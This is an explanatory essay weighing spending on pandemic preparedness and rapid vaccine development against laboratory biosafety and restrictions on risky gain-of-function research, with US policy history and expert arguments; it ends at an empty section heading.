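# Pandemic response or laboratory safety: where money and effort should go

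## What the choice is between

A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that spreads across many countries and infects a large number of people. Governments can reduce the harm from pandemics by making them less likely to start, or by preparing to detect and stop them quickly. Research on dangerous pathogens (the viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease) supplies much of the knowledge behind vaccines and drugs, but an accident in a laboratory that studies them could start an outbreak. Experts have therefore argued for years over whether to put faster vaccines and better outbreak detection first, or stricter control of laboratories and of the riskiest experiments.

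Most governments already have a vaccine programme and some laboratory safety measures, so the choice is where to put additional money and effort. For example, a finance minister might release another 100 million dollars, and a health minister would have to say where it would avert more harm. Political effort is also limited, because a parliament passes only so many health bills in a session and universities will accept only so many new rules. Money and political effort are not interchangeable. A vaccine factory takes mostly money, while a ban on a class of experiments costs the treasury little but can take years of argument.

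The natural unit for comparing the options is expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people amounts to 200,000 expected deaths a year, even though in most years nobody dies of it. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, reports modelling that puts the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at roughly 20 per cent over the next decade, and the average toll from all pandemics at about 2.5 million deaths a year. Models of this kind extrapolate from a short list of past outbreaks, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale. It also doesn't show how many of those expected deaths the next 100 million dollars would prevent if spent on pandemic response or on laboratory safety, which is the minister's question.

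### The pandemic cycle

*Disease Control Priorities*, fourth edition (DCP4), reviews the evidence on health spending for governments. In the opening chapter of its pandemic volume, Sharma and colleagues divide what a government can do into a cycle of four phases. Prevention makes an outbreak less likely to begin. Preparedness is the capacity a government builds before an outbreak so that it can detect and fight one quickly. Response is action after an outbreak has begun, from early attempts at containment to managing a full pandemic. Recovery means rebuilding health systems and communities afterwards, and it plays little part in the dispute.

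Most of what people mean by investment in pandemic response is, in these terms, preparedness, because nobody can train a corps of epidemiologists or build a vaccine plant in the first weeks of an outbreak. A government can pay now for the capacity to respond later: laboratory networks that spot unfamiliar viruses, hospitals that can take a surge of patients, and the means to develop and make medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests). The best-known target for this capacity is the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having these countermeasures ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

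Laboratory safety is one part of pandemic prevention. In the DCP4 framework, prevention includes any action against the factors that lead to human infection from an animal or from a laboratory pathogen. Most pandemics have begun with spillover, the passage of a pathogen from animals to people. To reduce spillover, governments monitor wildlife and livestock for new pathogens, contain outbreaks on farms and regulate the trade in wild animals. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 to 30 billion US dollars a year for such measures, but caution that the right level of spending is hard to determine because it is uncertain how well the measures work. Officials can only sample the enormous number of contacts between people and animals, but Sharma and colleagues think officials can and should monitor every laboratory.

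So a minister who accepts that prevention is better than cure still has to choose between prevention at farms and wildlife markets and prevention in laboratories, and good evidence for one would hardly help in judging the other. The evidence on laboratories is especially thin. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the DCP4 chapter on the subject, Williams, Lewis and colleagues found no data on the relative cost-effectiveness of ways to make laboratories safer. Experts advising on laboratory safety rely on their own judgement and on analogies with aviation and nuclear power. DCP4 does not rank laboratory safety against preparedness either. It recommends investment in every phase of the cycle, which is reasonable advice for a whole budget but less helpful in deciding how to spend the next 100 million dollars.

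### Accidents, misuse and containment

Laboratory safety includes both biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety measures protect people from accidental exposure to a pathogen or its accidental release. Biosecurity measures protect pathogens, and knowledge about them, from theft or deliberate misuse. Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, drew the same basic distinction for the US Senate in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*.

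Two cases from Williams and colleagues show why the distinction between biosafety and biosecurity matters. In 2007 a biosafety failure, a faulty effluent pipe at a British high-containment laboratory, released foot-and-mouth virus and caused a livestock epidemic that cost an estimated £47 million. In 2001 a biosecurity failure led to five deaths in the United States, when someone sent anthrax through the mail. The likely culprit was an employee of a biodefence laboratory who had taken the material from work. Better maintenance would have prevented only the leak, and stricter vetting of staff only the letters. "Laboratory safety" in the minister's choice covers both kinds of measure, and a given sum may buy much more of one than of the other.

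A laboratory-acquired infection is one that someone catches through work in a laboratory. Usually it goes no further than that person. The danger to the public is that the worker passes it on, as happened in 2004, when research on the SARS virus led to an outbreak of nine cases. Infections can also go unnoticed. In 2022 routine wastewater testing in the Netherlands picked up poliovirus, and investigators traced it to a laboratory worker who had no symptoms and whose infection would probably have been missed without the tests. Williams and colleagues conclude that there are far more infections than the record shows, partly because some go unnoticed and partly because those responsible have strong motives to conceal an accident.

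A laboratory's biosafety level (BSL) grades its containment from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The grades come from a manual that the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, began to develop in the 1980s. Most biomedical laboratories operate at BSL-1 or BSL-2 and work with organisms that experts consider low-risk. BSL-4 laboratories are for pathogens that cause life-threatening disease and have few or no treatments or vaccines. Williams and colleagues counted about 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 2022, including those under construction, up from only a few in the 1980s. They also counted at least 460 BSL-3 laboratories, including enhanced variants.

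A high grade does not guarantee containment, as the British leak came from a BSL-4 site. A pathogen's grade can also change. Wolinetz pointed out that once COVID-19 had spread widely, confining work on the virus to BSL-4 laboratories would have made no sense, because so few scientists could then have worked on vaccines and treatments. The manual leaves such decisions to professional judgement.

### Why "gain of function" is a disputed term

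Gain-of-function research literally means research that gives an organism new or stronger properties. This includes much ordinary biology, such as altering a bacterium so that it produces a medicine. The policy dispute concerns the small part of this research that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. Virologists objected to the label from the start. As Wolinetz recounted, they regarded it as a broad technical term in microbiology and a clumsy name for the few influenza studies that had caused the alarm. White House officials partly came to agree, and their 2017 guidance referred instead to "enhanced" pathogens with pandemic potential.

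The older term has since returned as "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is now an official category. The current definition comes from the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It covers research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, if the research could also cause significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatments, changing the range of hosts it infects, and re-creating an extinct agent. An earlier definition, in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), covered only research that seeks or achieves such an outcome. The current one also covers experiments that run a substantial risk of one, even if nobody wants that result.

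The category's scope depends on how officials interpret phrases such as "significant negative consequences". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, said that agencies could apply the 2026 wording in ways that range from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. This ambiguity also makes estimates of the risks or benefits of "gain-of-function research" hard to compare, since two experts may be counting different experiments.

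### US oversight since 2011

Much of the argument has taken place in the United States, which funds a large share of the research and whose rules other governments often draw on. The country has no overarching law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A licensing programme restricts who may hold certain listed agents. Otherwise, the government regulates laboratories mainly through conditions on its grants, so most of the rules below bind only institutions that take federal money.

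- 2011: Scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. A federal advisory board recommended against publication of two papers on the work and later reversed itself. Researchers on the virus voluntarily halted their experiments for about a year, as Yandell described in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.
- October 2014: After a series of safety lapses in federal laboratories, the NIH paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It allowed exemptions for urgent public health needs.
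- 2017: The White House issued guidance in January for the review of research on enhanced pathogens. In December the health department adopted a review that takes place before any funding decision, and the NIH lifted its pause.
- May 2024: The White House merged this review with separate rules on dual-use research, meaning research that others could turn to harm, and extended the scope to many more agents. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.
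- 5 May 2025: One day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.
- 20 July 2026: The government approved the replacement, more than ten months after the deadline. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, the first explicit prohibition of its kind according to the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the NIH's own instructions as pending and the research that the agency had flagged as paused.

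In 2012 people mostly argued about whether journals should publish the bird flu papers, but from 2014 they increasingly argued about whether anyone should do such experiments at all. The two sides came close to agreement once, over the 2024 policy. In Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who had pressed for tighter rules, called the policy "a very big step forward", and a spokesman for the American Society for Microbiology, which had feared excessive regulation, thought it struck a good balance. The policy never took effect, so nobody knows whether the agreement would have lasted once the rules were applied to real grant applications. Still, it suggests that many of the participants accept some special oversight and disagree mainly about which experiments should need it.

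### Three views and the facts that divide them

People who put response first hold that the next pandemic could come from any source, so additional money or effort should go to capacity that works against all of them. Those who put laboratory safety first hold that research could cause a pandemic as bad as any natural one, or worse, and that governments can prevent this by controlling work they often fund. A third group sees pathogen research as a form of preparedness, and holds that restricting it leaves the world less able to recognise and treat the next disease. The American Society for Microbiology took this position on the 2026 policy. Its chief strategy officer argued for investment in safe facilities and training rather than prohibition, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

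These views differ in emphasis, and one person can hold parts of several. Wolinetz defended research on dangerous pathogens and, in the same testimony, asked Congress to promote international biosafety standards and support the 100 Days Mission. Some of the disagreement is about values, since people differ over how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, but much of it is about facts.

One question is how much of the total risk comes from laboratories. Wolinetz told the Senate that there is very little evidence of pathogens escaping from a laboratory and causing an outbreak. Williams and colleagues list several escapes that experts generally accept, none of which caused a pandemic, but they regard the record as badly incomplete. Resolving the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 could by itself change the answer. If the laboratory share is very small, even perfect containment would save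 few expected lives.

Another question is whether the riskiest experiments lead to better vaccines or earlier warnings, and whether safer methods would have produced the same knowledge. A ban does little harm if safer methods would have worked, but may do a lot if they wouldn't. The case for putting response first depends on speed. A vaccine within 100 days helps a great deal if most deaths would have come later, but much less if the disease has already spread through most countries. For safety rules, the open questions are how many accidents they prevent, how much harmless work they delay, and whether dangerous work moves to places with weaker oversight.

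The value of each option depends on how much a government has already spent on the other. A country that can stop outbreaks early loses fewer lives to each laboratory accident, so it gains less from preventing one. Safer laboratories leave fewer outbreaks to respond to, though they don't reduce the number that start in animals. A minister who estimates the lives saved by each option separately and adds the two figures will therefore count some lives twice.

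## The case for putting rapid response first

Much of the argument for response comes from organisations that develop response capacity or track its progress. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine development, set out how to meet the 100-day target for vaccines in *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) covers progress towards the wider mission. Neither body opposes laboratory safety, and nor do Sharma and colleagues in DCP4, who rate mandatory biosafety standards, licensing and incident reporting as a high priority that costs little. CEPI (2026) lists biosecurity among the themes of its strategy for 2027 to 2031. People who put response first go further than these experts and conclude that the next 100 million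 dollars should go to response.

### Why response should come first

The main argument is that response capacity works whatever the source of the pathogen. A vaccine protects people equally well whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. Safety measures at laboratories or farms reduce only the risk from those places. A government can therefore invest in response without first working out where the next pandemic is likely to begin.

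Sharma and colleagues want plans to be "threat-agnostic" because governments tend to prepare for the last pandemic. In 2020 many followed influenza plans that stressed hand hygiene and clean surfaces, and their advice on ventilation came months late. Still, response capacity that works regardless of where a pathogen came from may not work against every pathogen. CEPI acknowledges that some future pandemic viruses may resist vaccines, as HIV has so far.

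Supporters also point out that one country's laboratory rules do not bind laboratories in another. The US funding ban of July 2026 does not cover laboratories that take no American money. The Secretariat found no universal standards for BSL-4 laboratories and no global system for tracking them. But a government can strengthen its own response without other countries' agreement. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan brought in mass testing, contact tracing and masks months before many other countries did, and Sharma and colleagues credit this early action for the lower transmission and milder economic disruption there in 2020.

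This advantage is only partial. A country can stockpile masks alone, but it depends on other countries for early warning, and it can't make a vaccine until someone shares the virus. CEPI warns that a government may keep quiet about an outbreak for fear that others will close their borders. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but in January 2026 they were still negotiating its rules for sharing pathogen samples, and the United States had left the organisation.

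Laboratory rules cannot prevent outbreaks that start outside laboratories. In 2025, Ebola viruses caused outbreaks in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Marburg virus caused outbreaks in Tanzania and Ethiopia, and chikungunya reached epidemic levels across 40 countries. Preventing the spread of disease in animals is difficult even when officials know about the threat. The H5N1 bird flu virus spread from wild birds to poultry and then to American dairy cattle. Sharma and colleagues blame poor farm biosecurity, since surveillance had already found the virus.

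Much of the same capacity is useful against ordinary outbreaks. In October 2017 a laboratory in Uganda that had received American support confirmed a case of Marburg, a highly fatal relative of Ebola. A rapid response team, partly staffed by graduates of a US-supported training programme, traced contacts and stopped the spread after three confirmed cases, all fatal (McCaffrey and Stroman, 2019, *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure*). Hospitals also need oxygen supplies and emergency wards every day, so this spending brings some benefit even without a pandemic.

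The size of that return remains unclear. The advisory council of the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, firmly supports such spending. Yet *Global Health Security and the Elusive Economic Lens*, a paper by the council's members, concedes that finance ministries still lack a widely trusted way to compare preparedness investments. A minister can find plenty of estimates of what pandemics cost, but much less on what a particular laboratory network or training programme would save.

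### What the money buys

**Surveillance.** Doctors usually suspect a new pathogen only after ruling out the common ones, sometimes weeks into a patient's hospital stay. Standard tests don't help much, because each finds only the pathogen it targets. Broad genomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can detect a virus for which no test exists. Sharma and colleagues suggest using it on patients with severe respiratory infections, and testing wastewater from airports and hospitals, where a signal appears after fewer infections than in a city's sewers. They argue for outside funding because a poor country bears the cost of such a system while the whole world benefits from its warnings.

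A vaccine platform is a way of making vaccines in which most ingredients and production steps stay the same from one disease to the next. For example, to make a new mRNA vaccine, developers replace the genetic instructions for one viral protein with those for another and keep nearly everything else. Factory staff already know the process, and regulators already have safety data on the shared parts. No single platform suits every outbreak, so the Secretariat recommends funding several.

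**Prototype vaccines.** Working out which part of a virus a vaccine should target can also take years. According to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, most scientists expect the next unknown viral threat to come from one of about 25 virus families that already cause disease in people. The virus-family approach is to develop and test a vaccine against a representative member of each important family, and keep the design and data in a library. If a relative of that virus starts an outbreak, developers adapt the prototype. COVID-19 vaccines came quickly partly because scientists had already studied the related SARS and MERS viruses.

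CEPI used to choose its projects pathogen by pathogen but now organises them by pathogen family, with nine families in its new strategy. In CEPI's example, Indian manufacturers that learn to make a vaccine against Nipah virus would also be better placed to make one against an unknown virus of the same family. The approach depends on members of a family being similar enough for work on one to apply to another, and CEPI admits that scientists can extrapolate between them only to a limited extent. It also expects that many of the prototype vaccines will never be used in an outbreak, which makes them hard to finance commercially.

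**Standby factories.** After regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines, supply was the main limit on global coverage for most of 2021. "Warm" factories are meant to prevent another shortage by making other products in normal times, which keeps staff and equipment ready, and switching to a pandemic vaccine within days or weeks. Sharma and colleagues want these factories spread across regions because countries that make vaccines sometimes restrict exports in a crisis. But a factory needs customers between pandemics, and demand for seasonal flu vaccine, an obvious product, is low in many poor countries.

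A standby trial network consists of hospitals and laboratories with trained staff, agreed trial designs and registers of willing volunteers. Pfizer's partnership with a trial company, formed before COVID-19, helped it recruit more than 44,000 people at 153 sites. Coverage elsewhere is patchy. When the Secretariat counted recent African trials for priority diseases, it found 429 in southern Africa, 407 of them in South Africa.

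**Protective equipment.** Masks and respirators are useful from the first day of an outbreak because they block particles regardless of the virus involved. DCP4 recommends stockpiles, reliable supply chains, and research into ventilation, air filtration, germ-killing ultraviolet light and better protective equipment. These measures do less against diseases that don't spread through the air, such as those spread by contaminated water.

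During COVID-19, governments and lenders negotiated most of the international funding after the outbreak had begun. Sharma and colleagues propose releasing money as soon as an outbreak crosses a threshold agreed in advance. The money could come from a contingency fund, insurance or both. They want the threshold to be simple and easy to verify, so that officials don't argue about it while the disease spreads.

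### The 100 Days Mission as a timeline

The 100 Days Mission calls for approved rapid tests, a first treatment with emergency authorisation, and a vaccine with emergency authorisation that is ready for production at scale, all by day 100. CEPI's vaccine plan is the most detailed. It counts the 100 days from when authorities recognise a pandemic threat, which may be weeks after the first infection.

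| Time | What happens | What must be ready before the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 30 | Developers adapt a prototype vaccine and make the first batches | Prototype vaccines, familiar platforms, warm factories, and surveillance that identifies the pathogen and shares its genetic sequence |
| Days 31 to 90 | Researchers test the vaccine in a rapidly growing group of volunteers | Trial sites, agreed trial designs, and immune markers that predict protection |
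| Days 91 to 100 | Regulators complete their review and authorise first use | Agreed emergency rules, and safety data on the platform already on file |
| After day 100 | Health services vaccinate the people at highest risk while trials continue | Manufacturing capacity, delivery systems and public trust |

Developers would have almost no time to spare in the first month. If a prototype vaccine against the pathogen already exists, CEPI thinks they could design the new vaccine in two days. Making the batches for trials would take an estimated five to seven weeks, even on a familiar platform. Developers would save time by running animal safety studies alongside the first human trials, but regulators would accept this only if they already had good data on similar vaccines.

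The testing stage differs most from normal practice. In a conventional trial, researchers wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease to show that the vaccinated group catches it less. Sixty days is too short for this, so researchers would instead measure volunteers' immune responses and infer that the vaccine protects them, which requires immune markers validated beforehand. The 60-day schedule also depends on a vaccine that works after a single dose, or a marker that predicts the effect of later doses from the first. CEPI would accept such evidence only for a very dangerous disease and the groups at highest risk, with larger trials continuing after authorisation.

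Vaccination would therefore start on day 100 for a limited group. Most people would wait longer, and countries would depend on testing, contact tracing and distancing in the meantime.

The fastest COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from publication of the viral sequence to authorisation. CEPI estimated in 2022 that developers with experience of a related virus could cut this to between 250 and 300 days by combining the best existing methods, while still completing full trials. Reaching CEPI's 100-day target would require saving at least another 150 days through work finished before the outbreak. Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, told the development news site Devex in 2022 that much of the work has to be done before the pathogen appears.

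These preparations also depend on one another. Mandeep Singh Dhingra of CEPI compares vaccine research, platforms and networks to a lamp, a light bulb and a power socket, which produce light only together. This is a good argument for funding the whole system, but it makes the minister's choice harder. Another $100 million for prototype vaccines may save little time if trials remain slow, but the same sum could achieve far more if it removed the last bottleneck.

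### Progress by January 2026

In its fifth annual assessment, the Secretariat judged that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines were furthest ahead. Nipah vaccine research had reached its first mid-stage human trial, and a WHO-backed programme had transferred mRNA technology to 11 partners in low- and middle-income countries. But across the 13 priority pathogens, only one vaccine candidate, a children's mpox vaccine, had moved into late-stage trials, and it did so during an active outbreak.

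Treatments were much further behind, after research funding for them fell by 63 per cent in 2023 and another 39 per cent in 2024. For H5N1, regulators had approved 18 vaccines, but the Secretariat found no treatment in clinical trials and no late-stage work on better tests. For Hantaan virus, which represents another priority family, it found no approved product and nothing in human trials, so developers would have to start almost from scratch if a virus from that family caused a pandemic.

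The slow progress on immune markers matters most for the timeline. The Secretariat recorded no new agreed markers of protection over the year, and without them the 60-day trial isn't possible for most diseases. It also found that detecting an outbreak rarely triggers automatic purchases of countermeasures, and that systems for rapid activation have not been tested enough. The Secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027, and as of January 2026 nobody had decided who would track progress after that.

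Supporters of response see these gaps as a reason to spend more, and there is still plenty to buy. The gaps also mean that the minister should not count on a 100-day vaccine when comparing response with laboratory safety today. CEPI's 250 to 300 days is a safer assumption for a virus with well-studied relatives, and a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus could take longer.

### Whether a response comes too late

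One objection is that a response begins only after people are infected, whereas successful prevention also protects those who would have been infected first. By the time regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, the world had recorded about 1.6 million deaths, and CEPI itself describes the pandemic as unstoppable by then.

Supporters reply that this is why speed matters. CEPI's *What will it take?* points out that a vaccine ready 100 days after release of the viral sequence would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases, compared with almost 70 million in December. Modelling that CEPI commissioned puts the lives saved at more than eight million. Supporters add that much of a response needs no vaccine. The Ugandan team, for example, stopped Marburg with contact tracing and community education. Prevention will sometimes fail, and a country without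 response capacity then has nothing to fall back on.

The reply is convincing about limiting the size of a pandemic, but less convincing about stopping one. By April 2020 the virus was already spreading on several continents, and many infections had not been recorded. A vaccine authorised that month, and available at first to only a few groups, would probably have saved many lives but not contained the outbreak. Containment would have required earlier detection and firm public health measures in the first weeks, when many governments were still waiting for proof that the virus passed between people. Even a response that met every target would not save people who died before day 100.

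## The case for putting laboratory safety first

People who put laboratory safety first argue that even a fast response cannot prevent every death from a pandemic. Some natural pandemics may be unavoidable, but nobody has to do an experiment that could start one. Two groups of American experts make this case but disagree sharply about response. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby want tight limits on the riskiest experiments alongside a strong response. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, and Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, also want such experiments controlled, but they consider much of the established preparedness programme a waste of money.

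Lipsitch and Inglesby, with various co-authors, have developed the argument in the most detail. The NIH leaders share its starting premise that research can add to the danger it is meant to reduce.

### A risk that people choose to create

The experiments at issue create potential pandemic pathogens, a term used by Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. These agents probably spread well between people, cause serious disease, meet little existing immunity and differ genetically from anything in circulation. Creating one adds a risk that, unlike the risk of a natural pandemic, a government can decline by not funding the experiment.

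Lipsitch and Galvani judge risky experiments by the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. The code requires that the risk of an experiment never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and that no other method could produce the same good for society. The US health department already asked whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. But an experiment to find out whether scientists can make a bird flu virus that spreads between mammals will always pass that test, because only making one can answer the question. Lipsitch and Galvani would ask more broadly whether the same resources could do as much for public health in a safer way, for example by developing a vaccine that works against many strains of flu.

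Lipsitch and Galvani think flu researchers have safer alternatives to making dangerous new viruses. Researchers can use computer models, compare the genes of existing viruses or test single viral proteins. These methods usually cost less and cover more variants. Lipsitch and Galvani accept that fully understanding how flu spreads will eventually require work on whole viruses, but they would begin with seasonal strains, to which people already have some immunity.

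Defenders of the experiments often reply that research brings benefits nobody can foresee. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) agree, but point out that the same is true of the research the money would otherwise support. This is a good answer to a general appeal to unforeseen benefits, but it doesn't settle the matter when virologists can name something specific that only a particular experiment would reveal.

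### Few experiments and little money

In November 2014 the NIH had more than 250 active projects with influenza, coronavirus, SARS or MERS in the title. That year's funding pause affected 18 of them, a number that negotiations were expected to reduce. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the affected work a "tiny portion" of infectious disease research and argued that scientists could do almost all the rest with little or no risk of starting a pandemic.

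Nine years later, Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues (2023), in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*, advised the White House to replace its list of 15 regulated agents with a test based on what an experiment might produce. Officials would review any work likely to yield a pathogen that spreads more easily or does more harm, regardless of which organism the work started with. But Inglesby and colleagues expected the vast majority of experiments on influenza, coronaviruses, HIV and tuberculosis to fall clearly outside the rules.

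Stopping a few projects costs little and frees their budgets for other work. The laboratories could continue the rest of their research on infectious disease.

The burden on research grows if officials draw the boundary of dangerous research badly. Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counted 40 projects that US agencies had paused in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Inglesby and colleagues had also warned that reviews were reportedly quite slow, and that the government would have to pay for enough staff to clear harmless work quickly.

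It is also uncertain how much of the total laboratory risk comes from these few experiments. The 2004 SARS outbreak began with a natural virus. Koblentz (2024), a biosecurity scholar, told the Senate that the 1977 influenza pandemic, whose strain was identical to one last seen in 1951, probably resulted from a faulty live vaccine or a vaccine trial. A ban on enhancing pathogens would have prevented neither event. Better biosafety might have prevented them, but it requires improving many laboratories, a much larger and more expensive task than stopping 18 projects.

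### Irreversibility and consent

Anthrax does not pass readily between people, so an accident with it mostly harms those directly exposed. But if a virus that spreads easily is released, scientists and health authorities may be unable to control it. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that nobody has ever contained a readily transmissible flu once it was widespread. Such a virus does not have to be exceptionally deadly to cause great harm. Inglesby and colleagues point out that the original COVID-19 virus killed fewer than 1 per cent of those it infected in most of the population, yet caused the most damaging pandemic in at least a century.

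Advocates of putting laboratory safety first take even small probabilities of an accident seriously. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each laboratory-year of work on a transmissible flu virus has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Published results also can't be recalled, and someone might use them to re-create a pathogen decades later, so Lipsitch and Inglesby want risk assessments to consider future misuse as well as what is possible today.

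Lipsitch and Inglesby favoured pausing research first and assessing the risks afterwards, because a government can lift a pause but cannot undo a pandemic. This reasoning is persuasive when the expected benefits of the research are small or available by other means. It is weaker if the research would have helped, because a natural pandemic could arrive during the pause, when it would be too late to do the missing work.

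Another concern is consent. Inglesby and colleagues argue that most Americans have neither consented to this research nor heard about it, even though their taxes often pay for it. People in other countries could be harmed too. Yet research rules already protect volunteers from much smaller harms, such as social stigma, and limit the suffering of laboratory animals. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid notes in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that the codes behind these rules were written for human subjects, but that Lipsitch and co-authors extend the underlying principles to everyone an experiment endangers.

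Consent can't work here as it does in a clinical trial, because no government could ask everyone in the world for it. Nobody consented to the natural pandemics that research might make less deadly, either. The consent argument is more useful for deciding who should judge the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby want people without a personal stake in the outcome to lead the assessment. That would keep the scientists who propose an experiment from deciding how much danger the public should accept.

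### Tight limits alongside a strong response

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the risks of experiments that make bird flu more transmissible clearly outweighed the benefits, but that other kinds of research paused in 2014 might resume after a proper assessment. They said they strongly supported research on dangerous pathogens in general.

Inglesby has pressed just as hard for response capacity. In testimony to the House of Representatives, *Preparing for and Responding to Future Public Health Security Threats*, Inglesby (2023) asked for faster vaccines, hospitals that can respond without advance warning, plentiful free tests from the start of an epidemic, and stronger federal and local health agencies. The same list of priorities included prevention, through both good animal husbandry and controls on laboratory work.

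According to Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*, Lipsitch would have been "95% supportive" of the May 2025 executive order if the Bush or Biden administration had written it. Lipsitch worried about how the order would work under a government that was also cutting research funding and shrinking health agencies. A minister who agreed with Lipsitch and Inglesby could spend all 100 million dollars on response and use political effort to restrict a few experiments.

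### The NIH leaders' case against the "playbook"

Bhattacharya and Memoli go much further in their November 2025 essay for City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that scientists have spent two decades following a pandemic "playbook" that failed against COVID-19 and may have caused it. They describe its three steps as collecting pathogens from the wild, testing which ones could infect people, and stockpiling vaccines and drugs against the most threatening.

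Collection means sending scientists to places such as bat caves to sample wildlife and bring the samples back to laboratories, often in large cities. Bhattacharya and Memoli object that an expedition could cause a spillover that would not otherwise have happened. This is possible, but they do not estimate how likely it is. A few trained teams would add very little to people's existing contact with animals, although the added risk could still matter if a team goes somewhere that people rarely visit.

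In the testing stage, scientists check whether a virus can enter human cells, and sometimes modify it to make this more likely. Bhattacharya and Memoli say that any such work could lead to a leak, even if it does not count as dangerous gain-of-function research. They call laboratory leaks common and note that safety standards differ between countries. But most laboratory infections do not spread beyond the worker, so frequent accidents do not necessarily lead to frequent outbreaks.

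Finally, governments award large contracts for vaccines and drugs against the pathogens that seem most dangerous. Bhattacharya and Memoli expect these products to fail, because researchers cannot test how well they protect people until an outbreak occurs, and because the pathogen that emerges will differ from the one in the collection. They also think stockpiles create a false sense of security and encourage officials to impose lockdowns. In their view, the scientists and companies that receive the money have a reason to exaggerate new threats and play down laboratory accidents.

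The objection about prediction has some force. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014 that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance. But a vaccine programme can help without predicting the exact strain, as research on SARS and MERS did for COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers can also test a prototype vaccine's safety and the immune response it produces before any outbreak. And the three steps leave out much of what governments do to prepare, as the physician Jeremy Faust and the virologist Angela Rasmussen point out in *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness*. The case against collecting bat viruses does not apply to hospital capacity, masks or contact tracing.

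Bhattacharya and Memoli would redirect the money to pathogens that already cause disease in people, and to better general health. They want public health agencies to encourage people to stop smoking, walk more, and control diabetes and high blood pressure, so that more of them survive the next pandemic. Faust agrees that a healthier population would have fewer deaths, but sees no reason to choose between better health and vaccines. Better general health would also bring benefits every year, which many stockpiles do not. Bhattacharya and Memoli give no estimate of what such a programme would cost or how many pandemic deaths it would avert. Health campaigns would also be a third use for the money, separate from laboratory safety and pandemic response.

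### The claim about Sweden

Bhattacharya and Memoli's main example is Sweden, which they say avoided lockdown and school closures. They also say it had the world's lowest age-adjusted excess deaths between March 2020 and December 2024, partly because Swedes are relatively healthy. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal times, so the result depends on how researchers calculate the expected number.

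Faust called the claim unsupported and could not tell where it came from. Faust also examined a published comparison by John Ioannidis and colleagues, which covers the period to the end of 2023 and shows Sweden doing well. However, it uses average deaths in 2017 to 2019 as its baseline, and death rates in many Swedish groups had been falling for years. Suppose a group's death rate was 104, then 102, then 100 in those three years. The average is 102, but the trend points to 98 in 2020. An actual rate of 101 in 2020 would be one below the average, suggesting fewer deaths than expected, but three above the trend, suggesting excess deaths. After accounting for the trend in the raw data, Faust concluded that Sweden did have excess deaths.

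Faust's criticism corrects Sweden's total but does not establish its rank, because death rates may have been falling elsewhere too, and the same correction would then raise other countries' figures. Sweden may well have done better than most, but the evidence does not establish that it came first. In a 2024 statement reported by New India Abroad, Bhattacharya made the more modest claim that countries without strict shutdowns fared no worse.

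Even if Sweden had the lowest death toll, that would not show that good general health was the reason. Faust found from Google's mobility data that Swedes largely stayed at home before vaccines arrived, without being ordered to. Sweden also has universal health care and mandatory sick leave. Any of these could have lowered the death toll, and comparing national totals cannot separate their effects.

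### Redfield and Moffit's call for both

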